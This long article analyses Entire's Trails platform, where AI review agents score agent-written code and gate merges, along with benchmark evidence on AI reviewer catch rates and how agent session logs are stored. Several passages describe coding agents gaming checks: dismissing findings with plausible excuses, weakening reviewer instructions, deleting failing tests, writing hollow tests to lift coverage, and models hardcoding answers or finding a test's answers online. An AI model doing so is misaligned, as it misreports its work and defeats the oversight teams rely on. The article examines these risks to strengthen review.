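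The coding agent can then revise the code and push again, which starts another round. Entire's home page encourages developers to let agents "loop until evals are green" (Entire calls scores "evals"). Nobody has to read anything during this loop. The loop will tend to improve the scores, but how much the code improves depends on how reliable the review agents are.

Cornelißen reports that a trail displays the current run of the review agents and the five before it, so people can see whether the scores are settling. Suppose the risk score over six pushes goes 40, 22, 9, 8, 7, 7 (again, invented numbers). The coding agent has probably dealt with the large problems, and further rounds may not achieve much. A sequence of 7, 30, 8, 26, 9, 28 is harder to interpret. Each fix might be breaking something else, or the review agent might be giving inconsistent scores to code of similar quality. Because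 the code changes between runs, a developer would have to run the review agent more than once on the same commit to find out which.

The six runs displayed could also span less than an hour if an agent pushes after nearly every action, which is how often some agents commit. A steady score doesn't prove that the code is good, since a review agent that misses the same flaw six times will also produce one.

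### What the scores measure

Entire's set of scores varies. According to Cornelißen, many of the company's own repositories use Security, Slop and Human Review Required. The sample trail on the home page has four scores, of which only Slop is on that list. The documentation has a default set that differs from both.

The last column below is a reading of the names, because Entire's glossary doesn't define the individual scores.

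| Score | Where it appears | Sample value | What it seems to ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Entire's own repositories, default set | None | Could the change let an attacker in? |
| Slop | Entire's own repositories, home page | Low | Is the code careless or padded, as AI output often is? |
| Human Review Required | Entire's own repositories | None | Does a person need to look at this? |
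| Risk | Home page, default set | 7% | How much could go wrong after the merge? |
| Intent drift | Home page, default set (as "drift") | 3% | How far has the code moved from the goal? |
| Test coverage | Home page | 84% | How much of the code do the tests run? |
| Confidence | Default set | None | How sure is the review agent of its assessment? |

An AI agent reads the change, follows the instructions for its particular score, and returns a rating with an explanation. Neither the glossary nor the documentation for setting up review agents gives a formula or a scale. A risk of 7 percent is probably a number the model chose because the change looked fairly safe, though it could mean that seven in a hundred such changes cause trouble. To support the second meaning, Entire would need to compare past scores with what happened after the merges, and it hasn't published such a comparison.

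Without a scale, scores are also hard to compare across projects. One team's review agent may give a change 20 percent while another team's gives the same change 5 percent, because their instructions differ. The scores are probably more useful within one trail, where the instructions normally stay the same between pushes and a sharp rise gives the developer a reason to look.

Test coverage is a special case because programmers can already measure it exactly. A coverage tool runs the tests and reports the percentage of the program's lines that they execute. Entire's 84 percent could come from such a tool or from a review agent's estimate, which would be less trustworthy. Even an exact figure only shows that the tests ran those lines, not that they checked whether the lines did the right thing.

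Intent drift is the most useful idea here for code written by agents, because a reviewer who knows the goal can catch problems that ordinary tests can't, such as an agent solving the wrong problem well or rewriting the login page while adding a rate limit. But the score's usefulness depends on how well the goal is written, and "add a rate limit to the public API" leaves many details unspecified.

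Human Review Required could have the largest effect on how a team works, because it rates whether the other ratings are enough. If the score is too cautious, people read changes they could have skipped, and if it is too lenient, a team that relies on it will merge code that someone should have read. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* gives a reason to worry about lenient scores. It tells reviewers that a coding agent has no information about a company's past incidents or about operating limits that aren't written down in the repository. A review agent that works from the same repository could easily have the same gap, and so fail to flag a harmless-looking change that needs a person's attention.

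### Findings and gates

A finding is one problem, such as a bug, a missing test or a regression (something that used to work and no longer does). Each finding has a severity and a location in the code. The home page shows two samples, each with its file name. In the high-severity one, an export feature skips an access check, so anyone with an account can read other teams' discussions. In the low-severity one, long invoice amounts overlap a status badge on narrow screens.

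According to Entire's glossary, every open finding blocks the merge until "you resolve or dismiss each one". But the finished trail on the home page reads "None blocking", which suggests that a finding can sometimes stay open without blocking the merge. Perhaps teams can exempt minor findings. Cornelißen lists open findings among the gates that a team sets for each repository, so the rule may well vary between repositories.

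A developer who dismisses a finding takes responsibility for it. If a coding agent can dismiss findings about its own code, the gate is much weaker, because the agent can remove an obstacle to merging by writing a plausible excuse. It isn't clear from the glossary entry whether agents can do this, so a team should find out before relying on the gate.

The other gates that Cornelißen mentions are passing CI tests and human approvals. The sample trail on the home page also has a line for deployment, with five of five passed. That trail is ready to merge but not yet merged, so the line presumably refers to trial installations of the branch, which many teams use to test a change before it reaches customers.

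Scores appear in neither list of gates, so as far as these descriptions go, a bad score doesn't stop a merge by itself, but an open finding can. A review agent might rate a change as risky because it touches old and fragile code, without being able to name a bug. With no finding to resolve, the trail could pass its gates, and the warning would only help if somebody looked at the score. A team that wants to be sure somebody looks has to require a human approval.

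Once the gates are satisfied, the merge itself is the usual Git operation.

### Writing custom review agents

Each repository has its own review agents, which a team can change in Entire's web interface or in files stored with the code. Entire's *runner*, the documentation for a command that manages those files, explains how to get started. The command is still experimental, and the program's main help page omits it.

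If a repository has no review agents, the command creates the default set from generic templates. It can then tailor them to the project using the documentation, the structure of the code, merged pull requests, issues, the places that keep changing in saved sessions, and the findings from past trails. By default it samples up to 20 recent pull requests, issues and trails. A language model rewrites the templates from this material, and the developer can preview the result as a diff. Entire advises checking the rewritten files before committing them.

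This is a sensible way to tailor a generic reviewer to a project. A project that has had several access bugs in its export code could get a security reviewer with instructions to look there. But one AI model then writes the instructions that other models use to judge the code, so an omission could affect every later review. Reading a few configuration files carefully is at least far less work than reading every change.

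Teams can also write reviewers for their own rules. A payments company might add one that only checks whether a change could write card numbers to a log. One of Cloudflare's reviewers similarly checks ordinary merge requests against the company's internal engineering rules.

Keeping the instructions in the repository gives them a history, like any other file, but the coding agent may also be able to edit them. GitHub warns in its guide that some agents get failing tests to pass by removing them or by making the test command ignore errors. An agent could likewise weaken the instructions of a reviewer that keeps objecting. This would work only if Entire took the instructions from the branch under review rather than the main version, and the *runner* documentation doesn't specify which it uses. Until that is clear, a team would be wise to have a person approve any change to these files.

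### Several repositories, and trails on GitHub

Large products often have code in several repositories. Adding a rate limit, for example, might mean changing the server in one repository and updating the library customers use to contact it in another, so that the library waits and retries after an error. An ordinary pull request covers only one repository, so this change needs two pull requests. Reviewers have to consider them together, and someone has to merge them in the right order.

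A single trail can cover both the server change and the library change, according to Cornelißen. This seems to be a late addition, because Entire's glossary still described a trail as covering "one branch and one pull request". It should help most with the review, because an agent with access to both changes could detect that the server sends one error code while the library expects another. Neither change shows this mismatch on its own.

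Merges are harder to combine across repositories because Git keeps a separate history for each one and has no single operation that merges into two at once. If the server change goes in and the library change then fails to merge, customers have half a feature. Entire could merge in a fixed order and undo the first merge if the second fails, but neither the home page nor Cornelißen describes such a mechanism.

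Teams that use trails on top of GitHub pull requests get scores and findings without moving their code, but they then have merge rules in both Entire and GitHub. Because the original code stays on GitHub, a developer could presumably merge there while a finding is still open on the trail, unless the team also configures GitHub to wait for Entire's result. This may not matter much during a trial, but it matters for a team that depends on the gates.

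### An example in two rounds

Entire's home page supplies only the finding about the export in this example. The rest, including every number, is invented.

A company makes a tool in which teams discuss their work on trails. A developer opens a trail with the goal "Add a button that downloads a trail's discussion as a file" and gives the job to Claude Code. The agent adds the button and also a server endpoint that takes a trail's number and returns its discussion.

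The existing page for reading a discussion checks that the visitor has signed in and belongs to the team that owns the trail. The agent's export code checks only that the visitor has signed in, so anyone with an account can put another team's trail number into the address and download that trail's discussion. Security engineers call this broken access control, and it is a common mistake in web applications.

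The agent has also written a test in which a team member exports a discussion from their own team and receives the file. The test passes because that part works. The agent pushes, and the review agents start.

| | After the first push | After the second push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | 62% | 9% |
| Intent drift | 4% | 3% |
| Slop | Low | Low |
| Test coverage | 91% | 92% |
| Open findings | One high, one low | None |
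| CI checks | 5 of 5 passed | 5 of 5 passed |
| Human approval | No | Yes |
| Ready to merge | No | Yes |

Most of the first column looks good. The tests pass and cover nearly all the code. The missing check doesn't lower coverage, because coverage tools count only lines that exist. Intent drift is low because the button meets the goal, which didn't specify who may use it. Only the risk score and the high-severity finding indicate a problem.

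The low-severity finding is that every exported file has the same name. The developer dismisses it, explaining that browsers add a number to repeated downloads.

The coding agent then addresses the serious finding by moving the team check into a shared function that both the page and the export call. It also adds a test that the server refuses a request for the file from someone on another team. After the second push, all the review agents inspect the branch again. The security problem is gone, and the developer marks the finding as resolved. The trail now shows both runs, with risk down from 62 to 9 percent.

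A colleague still has to approve the change. They can read only the finding and the dozen or so lines that fix it, or they might think about the goal and ask whether the file should include deleted comments. No review agent raised this question, because neither the goal nor the code answers it.

In this example the system works as Entire intends, because a review agent caught the flaw. If every review agent had missed it, the first push would have had passing tests, high coverage, low drift and probably a low risk score. The trail would have needed only an approval, and a colleague who looked at just the scores would have had no reason to withhold it.

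### Compared with a pull request that has AI review

Most teams considering Trails could already add AI review to their pull requests. Anthropic's *Code Review*, for example, has several agents analyse a GitHub pull request in the context of the full codebase and post their findings as comments on the relevant lines. The fair comparison for Trails is therefore a pull request that uses both a tool like this and branch protection, GitHub's settings for what must happen before a merge.

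CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, explains how the two work together in a guide called *Agentic Code Review*, the same title as Osmani's essay. A review agent can post its review as a comment, which GitHub doesn't count as an approval. The findings appear on the page without changing the merge rules. A team that wants the AI review to block merges can have the tool report a pass or a failure, and require a pass before merging. GitHub can also block a merge until someone has resolved every conversation on the pull request, so an unresolved comment from a review agent has much the same effect as an open finding on a trail.

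| | Pull request with AI review and branch protection | Trail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the goal is | In the description, or in a linked issue | In the trail, possibly before any code exists |
| What comes first on the page | The description, then events in order of time | Scores from the latest run |
| Results of earlier reviews | Spread through the timeline | Five earlier runs next to the current one |
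| What AI reviewers report | Usually comments, depending on the tool | Scores with reasons, and findings |
| What can block a merge | Failed checks, missing approvals, open conversations | Failed checks, missing approvals, open findings |
| Repositories covered | One | One or more |
| Record of the agent's session | Only if someone adds it | Linked through checkpoints |

The gates are not new, and Cloudflare and Anthropic both already have a team of specialised AI reviewers. A capable team could reproduce much of the rest on GitHub with a bot that keeps a table of scores at the top of the pull request description and updates it after each push.

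The trail page is more original. It puts the current state of the change first, whereas a pull request is arranged as a conversation, and the reader has to work out the state from what people and agents have written. Trails still seem to include discussion, since the sample finding is about other teams being able to read it. Putting the state first is probably better for someone who has to decide on many agent-written changes quickly. But when two engineers disagree about a difficult change, the conversation may be more valuable, and a row of percentages could distract from it.

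Entire's Human Review Required score has an AI agent assess whether each change needs a person's review at all, which is a bigger change than a new layout. With branch protection, a team decides in advance which changes need a person's approval, and the rule applies whatever an AI reviewer recommends. Even CodeRabbit, which has a commercial reason to promote AI review, writes that "Human reviewers keep merge authority". A team can ignore Entire's score and require an approval every time. But Entire advertises that teams can save time by merging without reading every line, and that depends on people trusting an assessment like this.

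### From the review command to Trails

Entire developed the reviewing part of Trails in public over several months. Its post *Bring Structure to Your Agent Workflows* (7 May 2026) introduced `entire review`, which sends a branch to several agents at once. The command runs on the developer's machine and shows the agents' results side by side in the terminal. Before the review begins, Entire adds the saved history behind each commit to the agents' instructions, which gives them some context for why the code looks as it does. Afterwards, it stores a record of the review with the next checkpoint.

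According to the command's current documentation, another agent, the judge, now combines the reviewers' reports into a final verdict. The May post doesn't mention this step. Entire's tutorial *Run Cross-Agent Reviews on Agent Work* demonstrates it with a small app that displays departures from a fictional airport. Codex writes the app, Codex and Claude Code review it, and Codex judges the reviews. Having Codex judge criticism of its own work is an odd arrangement to teach beginners, though the tutorial allows for other agents.

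Entire advises developers to compare the problems that several agents found with those that only one found, and to separate the problems that must block the merge from those that can wait. The command can also list the saved findings, but Entire notes that this view doesn't apply any fixes. The developer or their agent has to make the changes and push again.

By 18 June, the changelog for Entire's command-line program mentioned a command for creating trails. One entry, for a change to parsing code, has the note "trail finding" in brackets, which suggests that a finding on a trail prompted the change. Entire was therefore working on trails, and probably using them, at least four months before it opened the forge.

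Trails kept the parallel reviewers, but Cornelißen describes them as giving separate scores and mentions no judge. A judge's single verdict is quicker to read, but it can hide a disagreement, such as when one reviewer rates a change as dangerous and another rates it as fine. Separate scores show that disagreement to the person deciding.

Trails also made the review much harder to avoid. Entire's *Review Profiles* explains that a team can share one setup for the review command, including the reviewers, judge and instructions, but a developer's local setup takes priority over it. Developers also start the review themselves, so they can forget to run it. On a trail, the review agents run on every push, away from the developer's machine, and the team can make the agents' findings a condition of the merge.

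## Can review agents' scores replace reading the code?

The gates on a trail are only as reliable as the review agents they depend on. According to Bishop, Entire says the scores let developers merge a change without reading every line. To judge that claim, a team would want to know what share of serious defects the agents catch and how many of their findings are false alarms.

Entire doesn't seem to have published error rates for Trails. Its home page shows sample scores without them, and Cornelißen's summary of the launch post doesn't mention any. Entire has tested its search feature, however. *Introducing Agentic Search for Code and Context* (Drenova, 2026) reports that an agent answered correctly in 81 of 90 test runs with the feature, and the same agent in 70 of 90 without it. A comparable test of Trails would be easy to design. Entire could take a few hundred changes with known bugs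 and count how many of the bugs its review agents report.

The home page also makes a milder claim, that the scores flag errors so reviewers can concentrate on what matters. This implies that someone still reads at least part of the code.

### How many defects AI reviewers catch

Entire's review agents run on Claude Code and Codex, and outside researchers have tested both as reviewers. The largest set of results comes from *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which scored 15 AI review tools between 16 February and 20 April 2026 on about 88,000 merged public GitHub pull requests that the tools had commented on. An AI model listed each tool's suggestions and the problems that the developer went on to fix, then matched the two lists. Developers acted on 63.4 percent of the median tool's suggestions. The median tool had pointed out 35.5 percent of the problems that developers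 fixed.

In the last month of that period, Claude pointed out 46 percent of the fixed problems, and developers acted on 59 percent of its suggestions. Codex pointed out 34 percent of those problems, but developers acted on 67 percent of its suggestions.

These catch rates probably overstate the share of all defects that the tools catch. The data leaves out bugs that both the tool and the developer missed, and a tool gets credit for a problem that the developer fixed only because the tool mentioned it. Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the results. Most of them work for Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.

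Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, took 174 bugs that open-source Python projects had eventually fixed, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and had AI reviewers inspect that pull request. The best systems caught about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist caught only 8.1 percent, although the AI models that graded the reviews rated 78 percent of its comments as useful. A team that judged this tool by its comments would rate it highly without learning which bugs it had missed.

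Even the best result may overstate the review agents' ability. Pereira and colleagues first had an AI model discard bugs it classified as undetectable from the code change alone. The remaining bugs come from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of coding ability. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI stopped using that test in February because leading models could reproduce some of its fixes word for word from their training data.

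*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) pairs each issue with a test that fails while the issue is in the code, which avoids much of the argument over what counts as a real problem. The reviewers included Claude Code and Codex.

| Source | What the AI reviewers had to find | Share they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, field data | Problems that developers fixed after the review | 35.5% for the median of 15 tools |
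| Zhang and colleagues, fixed test set | 136 issues that experts had listed in 50 pull requests | 46.7% for the median commercial tool |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Issues that a failing test can confirm | About 40% |
| Pereira and colleagues | 174 known bugs in Python projects | About 33% for the best systems |

The four results are fairly close, given how much the researchers' methods differed. The AI reviewers in these studies usually missed more than half of what they were supposed to find.

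How much a clean review lowers the risk of a serious defect depends on how many defects the agents catch. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of a team's 100 changes contain a serious defect, and the review agents catch four of them without raising any false alarms. Six of the 96 changes that look clean are still defective, so a clean review lowers the chance of a serious defect from 10 percent to about 6 percent, which is hardly a reason to stop reading the code. If the agents caught nine of the ten, the chance would fall to about 1 percent, which many teams would reasonably accept for ordinary code.

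### Large changes, serious bugs and newer models

The size of a change affects these results more than any other factor Zhang and colleagues examined. The tools pointed out 59.9 percent of the problems that developers fixed in changes of up to 50 lines, but 26 percent in changes of 1,000 lines or more. The decline was similar for every tool.

Entire's sample trail adds 1,230 lines, which puts it in the largest size group. Developers are most tempted to rely on scores for changes that long, but AI reviewers also miss the most in them. Teams that want to use the scores would do better to have their agents deliver work in small pieces, though they would then have more trails to approve.

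The bugs that review agents miss would matter less if they were mostly trivial, but the evidence on that is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that the tools caught critical problems at almost the same rate as low-severity ones, 37.7 percent compared with 35.4 percent. In tests by Pereira and colleagues, the two best systems caught 46 and 49 percent of high-severity bugs and about 26 percent of medium ones, so they still missed about half of the serious bugs.

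All of these numbers come from older models. The field data end in April, and the best systems in *CR-Bench-v2* used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Entire's review agents can use better models today and presumably catch more problems.

It is hard to guess how many more issues newer models will catch, because the software around a model also limits what it finds. Zhang and colleagues built a simple review agent and ran it with three combinations of models, the newest of which was GPT-5.5. Each combination found 48 issues in the fixed test set, or about 35 percent. But with a different agent, which sends the whole change to a model at once, the catch rate varied by 15 percentage points between models. In the field data, Codex's combined score for accuracy and coverage rose by 4.1 points the day OpenAI moved its reviews to an updated model. That is a useful gain, but it would take many such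 gains before a clean score meant that a change was probably safe.

Entire could settle much of this by testing its agents on a public benchmark. GitHub released one in October, and *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes it as built on representative GitHub pull requests. Entire may not want to be graded on its main competitor's test, but the other benchmarks are also available.

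### False alarms and ignored comments

In the field data, developers ignored more than a third of the median tool's suggestions. Some of those suggestions may still have been right, since a developer can agree with a comment and leave the fix for later. Zhang and colleagues therefore also had experts assess 150 comments without knowing how the developers had responded. The experts found that 91 comments identified a real problem, 25 were only partly right, and 34 were wrong.

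On a trail, a developer has to resolve or dismiss a false alarm like any other finding. If the coding agent handles it, the agent may rewrite working code and introduce bugs. A developer who sees many false alarms may also start dismissing findings out of habit, including real ones.

The field data are also a good argument for Entire's gates. On more than half of 518,000 merged pull requests with an AI review, nobody commented or added a commit after the review. In some cases the tool probably found no problems. In others the developer may have read the review and disagreed, or never opened it. The data don't separate these cases, but a gate on open findings would, because someone would have to act on each finding before the merge.

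Allowing a merge because review agents found nothing is dangerous, since bugs that no agent reports will get through. Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should "assist human reviewers, not gate merges". Blocking a merge because an agent found something still seems reasonable, since developers can always dismiss the finding.

### When several reviewers miss the same bug

Entire runs several review agents on each push, which should help if they make different mistakes. The following calculation again uses invented numbers, which are much more favorable to the agents than the benchmark results. Each agent misses 20 percent of serious defects. In the middle column, the agents miss defects independently of one another. In the last column, every agent misses the same 10 percent of defects, and each also misses one in nine of the rest, for the same total of 20 percent.

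| Number of agents | All miss the defect, independent misses | All miss the defect, 10% invisible to every agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 4% | 11.1% |
| Three | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Four | 0.16% | 10.0% |

If the agents miss defects independently, the chance that all three miss a given defect is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If they share the blind spot, the chance is the 10 percent of defects that none of them can see plus 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1 percent. Out of 1,000 serious defects, three agents would let through 8 in the first case and 101 in the second. In the second case, adding a fourth agent would cost more and catch almost no additional defects.

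Each agent misses 20 percent of defects in both columns, so a team has to check how often the agents miss the same defect to tell which column it is in. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure for question answering that would adapt well to code review. Among cases where at least one of two models is wrong, the measure is the share in which both give the same wrong answer. The equivalent for code review would be the share of defects missed by at least one agent that both agents missed. In the table's example, that share is 11 percent with independent misses and 38 percent with the blind spot.

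Most research on shared errors uses multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to see whether two models made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that similar models and more accurate models do so more often. If that also applies to code review, better models will miss fewer bugs, but a second model will be less likely to catch the bugs the first one misses.

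*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and they tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, and the models are old, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between Claude Code and Codex as proof that a change is sound.

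The evidence from code review itself is more encouraging. In the fixed test set that Zhang and colleagues used, 20 tools together found all but six of the 136 issues, although a typical tool found fewer than half. If the tools missed issues independently, together they would almost certainly have found all 136, so they tend to miss some of the same ones. But four of the six were minor style issues. The simple agent that found 48 issues with each combination of models found a different set each time. Using both Claude Code and Codex should therefore catch more than using either one twice.

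The test set probably lacks bugs that are hard for everyone to spot, because experts had to notice an issue before it could be included. A team that ran 20 tools would also get the false alarms from all 20.

How the reviewers' results are combined also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. A majority vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

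Trails handles disagreement between review agents fairly well, because one agent's finding can block a merge and the other agents can't outvote it. Somebody still has to recognise that the finding is correct. If another AI agent decides, it may make the same mistake as the agents that saw no problem.

A trail's agents also check for different problems. The agent that scores careless code may not report a missing access check, since that is the security agent's job. A change with four scores may therefore have been checked only once for each kind of problem. For code where security matters, a team could try setting up two security reviewers, one on Claude Code and one on Codex.

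### Revising until the scores are good

Entire suggests letting a coding agent revise until the scores are green. This can improve the code a great deal, because feedback helps agents. *hal lightning talk*, a set of slides about tests of AI agents, reports that agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could check a possible solution. Pereira and colleagues also found that reviewers caught more bugs when they criticised and revised their own reviews.

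But an agent can sometimes satisfy a check without doing the work. The same slides describe an older model, DeepSeek V3, which had to reproduce the results of a research paper. It couldn't process one of the files it needed, so it wrote a value directly into its code and gave that as its answer. During a web search, another older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, came across the page for the test it was taking and found the answer there.

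On a trail, the shortcut could be less obvious. Suppose a review agent lowers the test coverage score because nothing tests the new rate limit. The coding agent could write a test that sends 101 requests and confirms that the last one fails. Or it could write a test that runs the same code and checks only that the server hasn't crashed. Both would raise coverage, but only the first would catch a rate limit that doesn't work.

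The coding agent can do this without intending to, because it tries changes until the complaint goes away, and some changes do that without fixing the problem. Text inside a change can also influence the model that reviews it, so a better score may reflect that text rather than better code.

Luck can have the same effect. Suppose a review agent notices a certain flaw in 60 percent of its runs, and the coding agent keeps pushing changes that don't fix it. The chance that at least one run has missed the flaw is 40 percent after one push, 64 percent after two and 78 percent after three. A coding agent that stops at the first good score will usually get one within a few pushes.

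Findings offer more protection than scores here, because a finding stays open after a lucky run, at least if the coding agent can't dismiss it. A team could also keep one reviewer out of the loop and run it once at the end, preferably on a different model from the one that wrote the code, so that the coding agent can't adjust its work to that reviewer beforehand. If the agent could revise its code against the final result and try again, the last reviewer would become part of the loop too.

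### What human reviewers miss

Entire's supporters reasonably reply that people don't read code very carefully either. StationLM's *Rethinking Git for the Age of Coding Agents* quotes Scott Chacon, a co-founder of GitHub, asking whether developers really go through every line of a pull request. He thinks agents are very good at that. Madrona argues that reading line by line can't keep up with agents that work around the clock and produce hundreds of variants. Madrona is an investor in Entire, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

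The 174 bugs in *CR-Bench-v2* support the reply better than either quotation does. Each was in a pull request that the project merged, so it had got past whatever review the project did at the time. An AI reviewer that catches a third of such bugs is catching bugs that people missed. But the benchmark can't be used to compare people with AI, because it leaves out every bug that a human reviewer caught before the merge.

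None of these studies measured how many defects people would have caught in the same changes. The experts who worked with Zhang and colleagues assessed the tools' comments but did not review the pull requests themselves. So the low catch rates don't prove that AI reviewers are worse than human reviewers.

All of this supports adding AI review, but Entire is also offering a reason to read less code. Suppose a person catches half of the serious defects and the review agents catch 40 percent, again with invented numbers and independent misses. Together they catch 70 percent. If the person stops reading because the agents are reviewing the code, the team catches only 40 percent, which is less than the person caught alone.

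A team could reasonably stop reading some changes but not others. Scores and tests may be enough for a small change to an internal report, where a mistake is easy to notice and undo. Code that handles logins, payments or the deletion of customers' data still needs to be read, because a missed defect there is far worse than losing an hour of a developer's time. Large changes also need to be read, because AI reviewers miss so much in them.

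Entire's gates can require a person's approval, but Cornelißen describes them as settings for a whole repository. If a team can't limit that requirement to certain files or sizes of change, it has to require approval for every change or rely on the Human Review Required score, which can miss risky changes too.

Cornelißen also mentions that when a team's prepaid credit runs out, the review agents stop but the rest of the platform keeps working. A change that no agent has inspected has no open findings, so a gate that checks only for open findings might let it through. A team should test this case before relying on the gate.

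### Who is accountable for an unread change

A person who approves a change after reading it is roughly saying that they understood the code and thought it was safe. On a trail, an approver may have looked only at the scores, so it would help for teams to record what each approver read.

Dolezal gives the example of an agent that changes how a private service retries failed requests. Someone on the team reviews the new behaviour and approves the deployment, and the team can trace the running program back to the commit that person approved. After a failure, it is useful to know who approved the change, but it helps much more if that person can explain the code. If nobody has read it, the team has to learn how it works while the service is down.

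When developers use an agent to change their own project, holding them responsible is probably enough. In a company, someone else often makes the choice to skip reading the code. A manager may have set the gates and told developers to trust them, or given developers so many changes to approve that they couldn't realistically read them all. Blaming the developer who approved the change would then excuse the manager who made that choice.

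Suppose the review agents had missed the export bug in Entire's sample finding, and a developer had approved the change based on its scores, as company policy allowed. Customers would hold the company responsible, whichever model had reviewed the code. Inside the company, the developer could fairly say they had followed the policy. Whoever wrote the policy would have to explain why they thought the scores were reliable enough, and Entire has not yet given them any error rates to support that judgment.

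## How agent sessions are stored and reused

If nobody read a change before the merge, the agent's session may be the only record of why the code was written that way, and sessions are easy to lose. In *Agent-Written Code Needs More Than Git*, Danjou recalls trying to resume a Claude Code session after restarting his computer. The session was gone, and he couldn't tell what information the agent had when it made certain decisions. He wrote a small script that adds the session's ID to each commit but doesn't save the conversation. Entire's command-line program adds the ID and saves the conversation.

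Soon after the program's release in February, Danjou had Claude Code read its source code and explain it to him. Most of the details below about the first version come from his account, *How Entire Works Under the Hood*, and Entire's documentation agrees with it on the main points.

### Capturing the session

The setup command, `entire enable`, adds seven hooks to Claude Code's settings. Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at particular moments, in this case when a session starts or ends, when the developer submits a prompt, when the agent finishes a turn or updates its to-do list, and before and after the agent gives part of the job to a second agent. Entire stores the second agent's work as a session nested inside the first agent's session, according to Entire's *Core concepts*.

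Claude Code already writes every message, tool call and result to a log file on the developer's machine. At the end of a turn, it gives Entire's program the location of that file. The program extracts the prompts, the names of the edited files, the last reply and the number of tokens (the units of text that AI models process and vendors charge for). Entire has no independent record of the conversation, so anything Claude Code leaves out of its log will also be missing from the checkpoint.

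The program also takes a snapshot of the project after each turn, so the developer can go back to an earlier state. It puts the snapshots on a separate "shadow branch" that stays on the developer's machine, because saving each one as an ordinary commit would clutter the project's history. It builds each snapshot in memory without changing the working files. Git stores identical files only once, so the snapshots take up little space.

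### Linking the session to a commit

When the developer or the agent commits, a Git hook adds a line with the checkpoint's ID to the commit message. A second hook runs just after the commit, copies the session into permanent storage and removes the shadow branch. A third sends the stored session to the server with the next push.

In the February version, permanent storage was a single branch called `entire/checkpoints/v1`. It shares no history with the code, so the sessions don't appear in the project's normal log. Each checkpoint has a folder on that branch:

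| File | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| `metadata.json` | A summary, the token count and an estimate of who wrote what |
| `0/full.jsonl` | The whole transcript |
| `0/prompt.txt` | The developer's prompts |
| `0/context.md` | Context that the program generates |

If a commit draws on more than one session, the next goes into a folder called `1`, and so on. The program chooses checkpoint IDs at random, so two developers will almost never create the same one. This lets the program merge their stored sessions by combining the folders.

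To estimate who wrote what, the program compares the project with the last snapshot each time the developer submits a prompt, before the agent starts work, and counts any difference as the developer's. In Danjou's example, the agent wrote 150 lines, and the developer added 25 and modified 10 of the agent's. The program reports that the agent wrote 85.7 percent, which is 150 divided by 175. The 10 modified lines don't affect the result, even if one of them fixed a serious bug.

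### What later versions changed

The biggest change is to permanent storage. According to Entire's *Checkpoint storage*, new setups since version 0.10.0 give each checkpoint its own ref, a named pointer inside a Git repository, so agents that finish at the same moment no longer compete to update one shared branch. Older repositories keep the branch until someone switches them over, and the program can read both formats.

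An ordinary `git clone` copies branches but not refs of this kind, unless the developer asks for them. If a team that relies on clones as backups loses its server, it could be left with all the code but none of the newer sessions.

Danjou listed four weaknesses in the first version, and Entire has since addressed some of them. He worried that everyone with access to a repository could read the agents' conversations. They still can by default, but teams can now keep checkpoints in a separate repository or only on their own machines. He also said the first version lacked a link between sessions and pull requests. Trails now group the checkpoints that belong to a change.

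His third complaint was that squash merging, which combines several commits into one, breaks the link to the session. Scarlett (2026) writes in *The Entire CLI* that the link can survive a squash because the ID is in the commit message. They can both be right, because a squash produces a new message and the link survives only if that message keeps the ID lines. A team that squashes its commits should check this early, since a missing ID is easy to miss until someone needs the session.

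The fourth problem was that stored sessions accumulate indefinitely, including those from abandoned experiments. The new format is meant to keep pushes and reads fast as sessions accumulate, but it doesn't reduce the amount stored.

### One commit and the question it leaves open

This example is invented. An agent adds the rate limit from earlier, and the commit message reads:

```
Limit each client to 100 requests a minute

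Entire-Checkpoint: a3b2c4d5e6f7
```

Six months later the service is slow again, and a developer wants to lower the limit to 60. The diff shows the number 100, the code that counts requests and a test that sends 101 of them, but not whether 60 would be safe.

The developer runs `entire checkpoint explain` on the commit. According to Entire's *Inspect in CLI*, the command can find the checkpoint from the commit and show either a short summary or the full transcript. In the transcript, the agent was originally prompted to set a limit that wouldn't affect existing customers. It first tried 60, then searched a week of request logs, found a customer whose nightly import reached 85 requests a minute, and raised the limit to 100. Lowering the limit to 60 would break that import unless the customer has since changed it.

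The transcript might instead show that the agent picked 100 without looking at anything. That would help too, because the developer would know that nobody had a particular reason for the number.

### Are session logs the most important artifact?

In July, Dohmke hypothesized that session logs matter most. His reasons were that agents that can read old sessions will stop repeating mistakes, which saves tokens, and that people will understand and check changes faster.

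Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because a company would still have a working product if it lost its session logs, but not if it lost its code. Agents trying to rebuild the program from the old prompts would be unlikely to produce the same one. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the logs contain useful information a team can't get anywhere else. The nightly import is an example. How useful the information is depends on whether people and agents can find it and trust it.

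The one sentence that explains a decision is hard to find because it can be anywhere in a long session log, much of which records the agent finding its way around. Drenova, in *How We Improved Agentic Search*, analysed 1,983 checkpoints from the project in which Entire develops its command-line program. They contained 202,142 tool calls, about 100 per checkpoint, and nearly half were searches and file reads. Corvoysier (2026), in *Give Your Coding Agents a Memory You Own*, calls session logs only "potential memory" until a tool indexes and ranks them. He was introducing such a tool from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, but his point also applies to Entire's logs.

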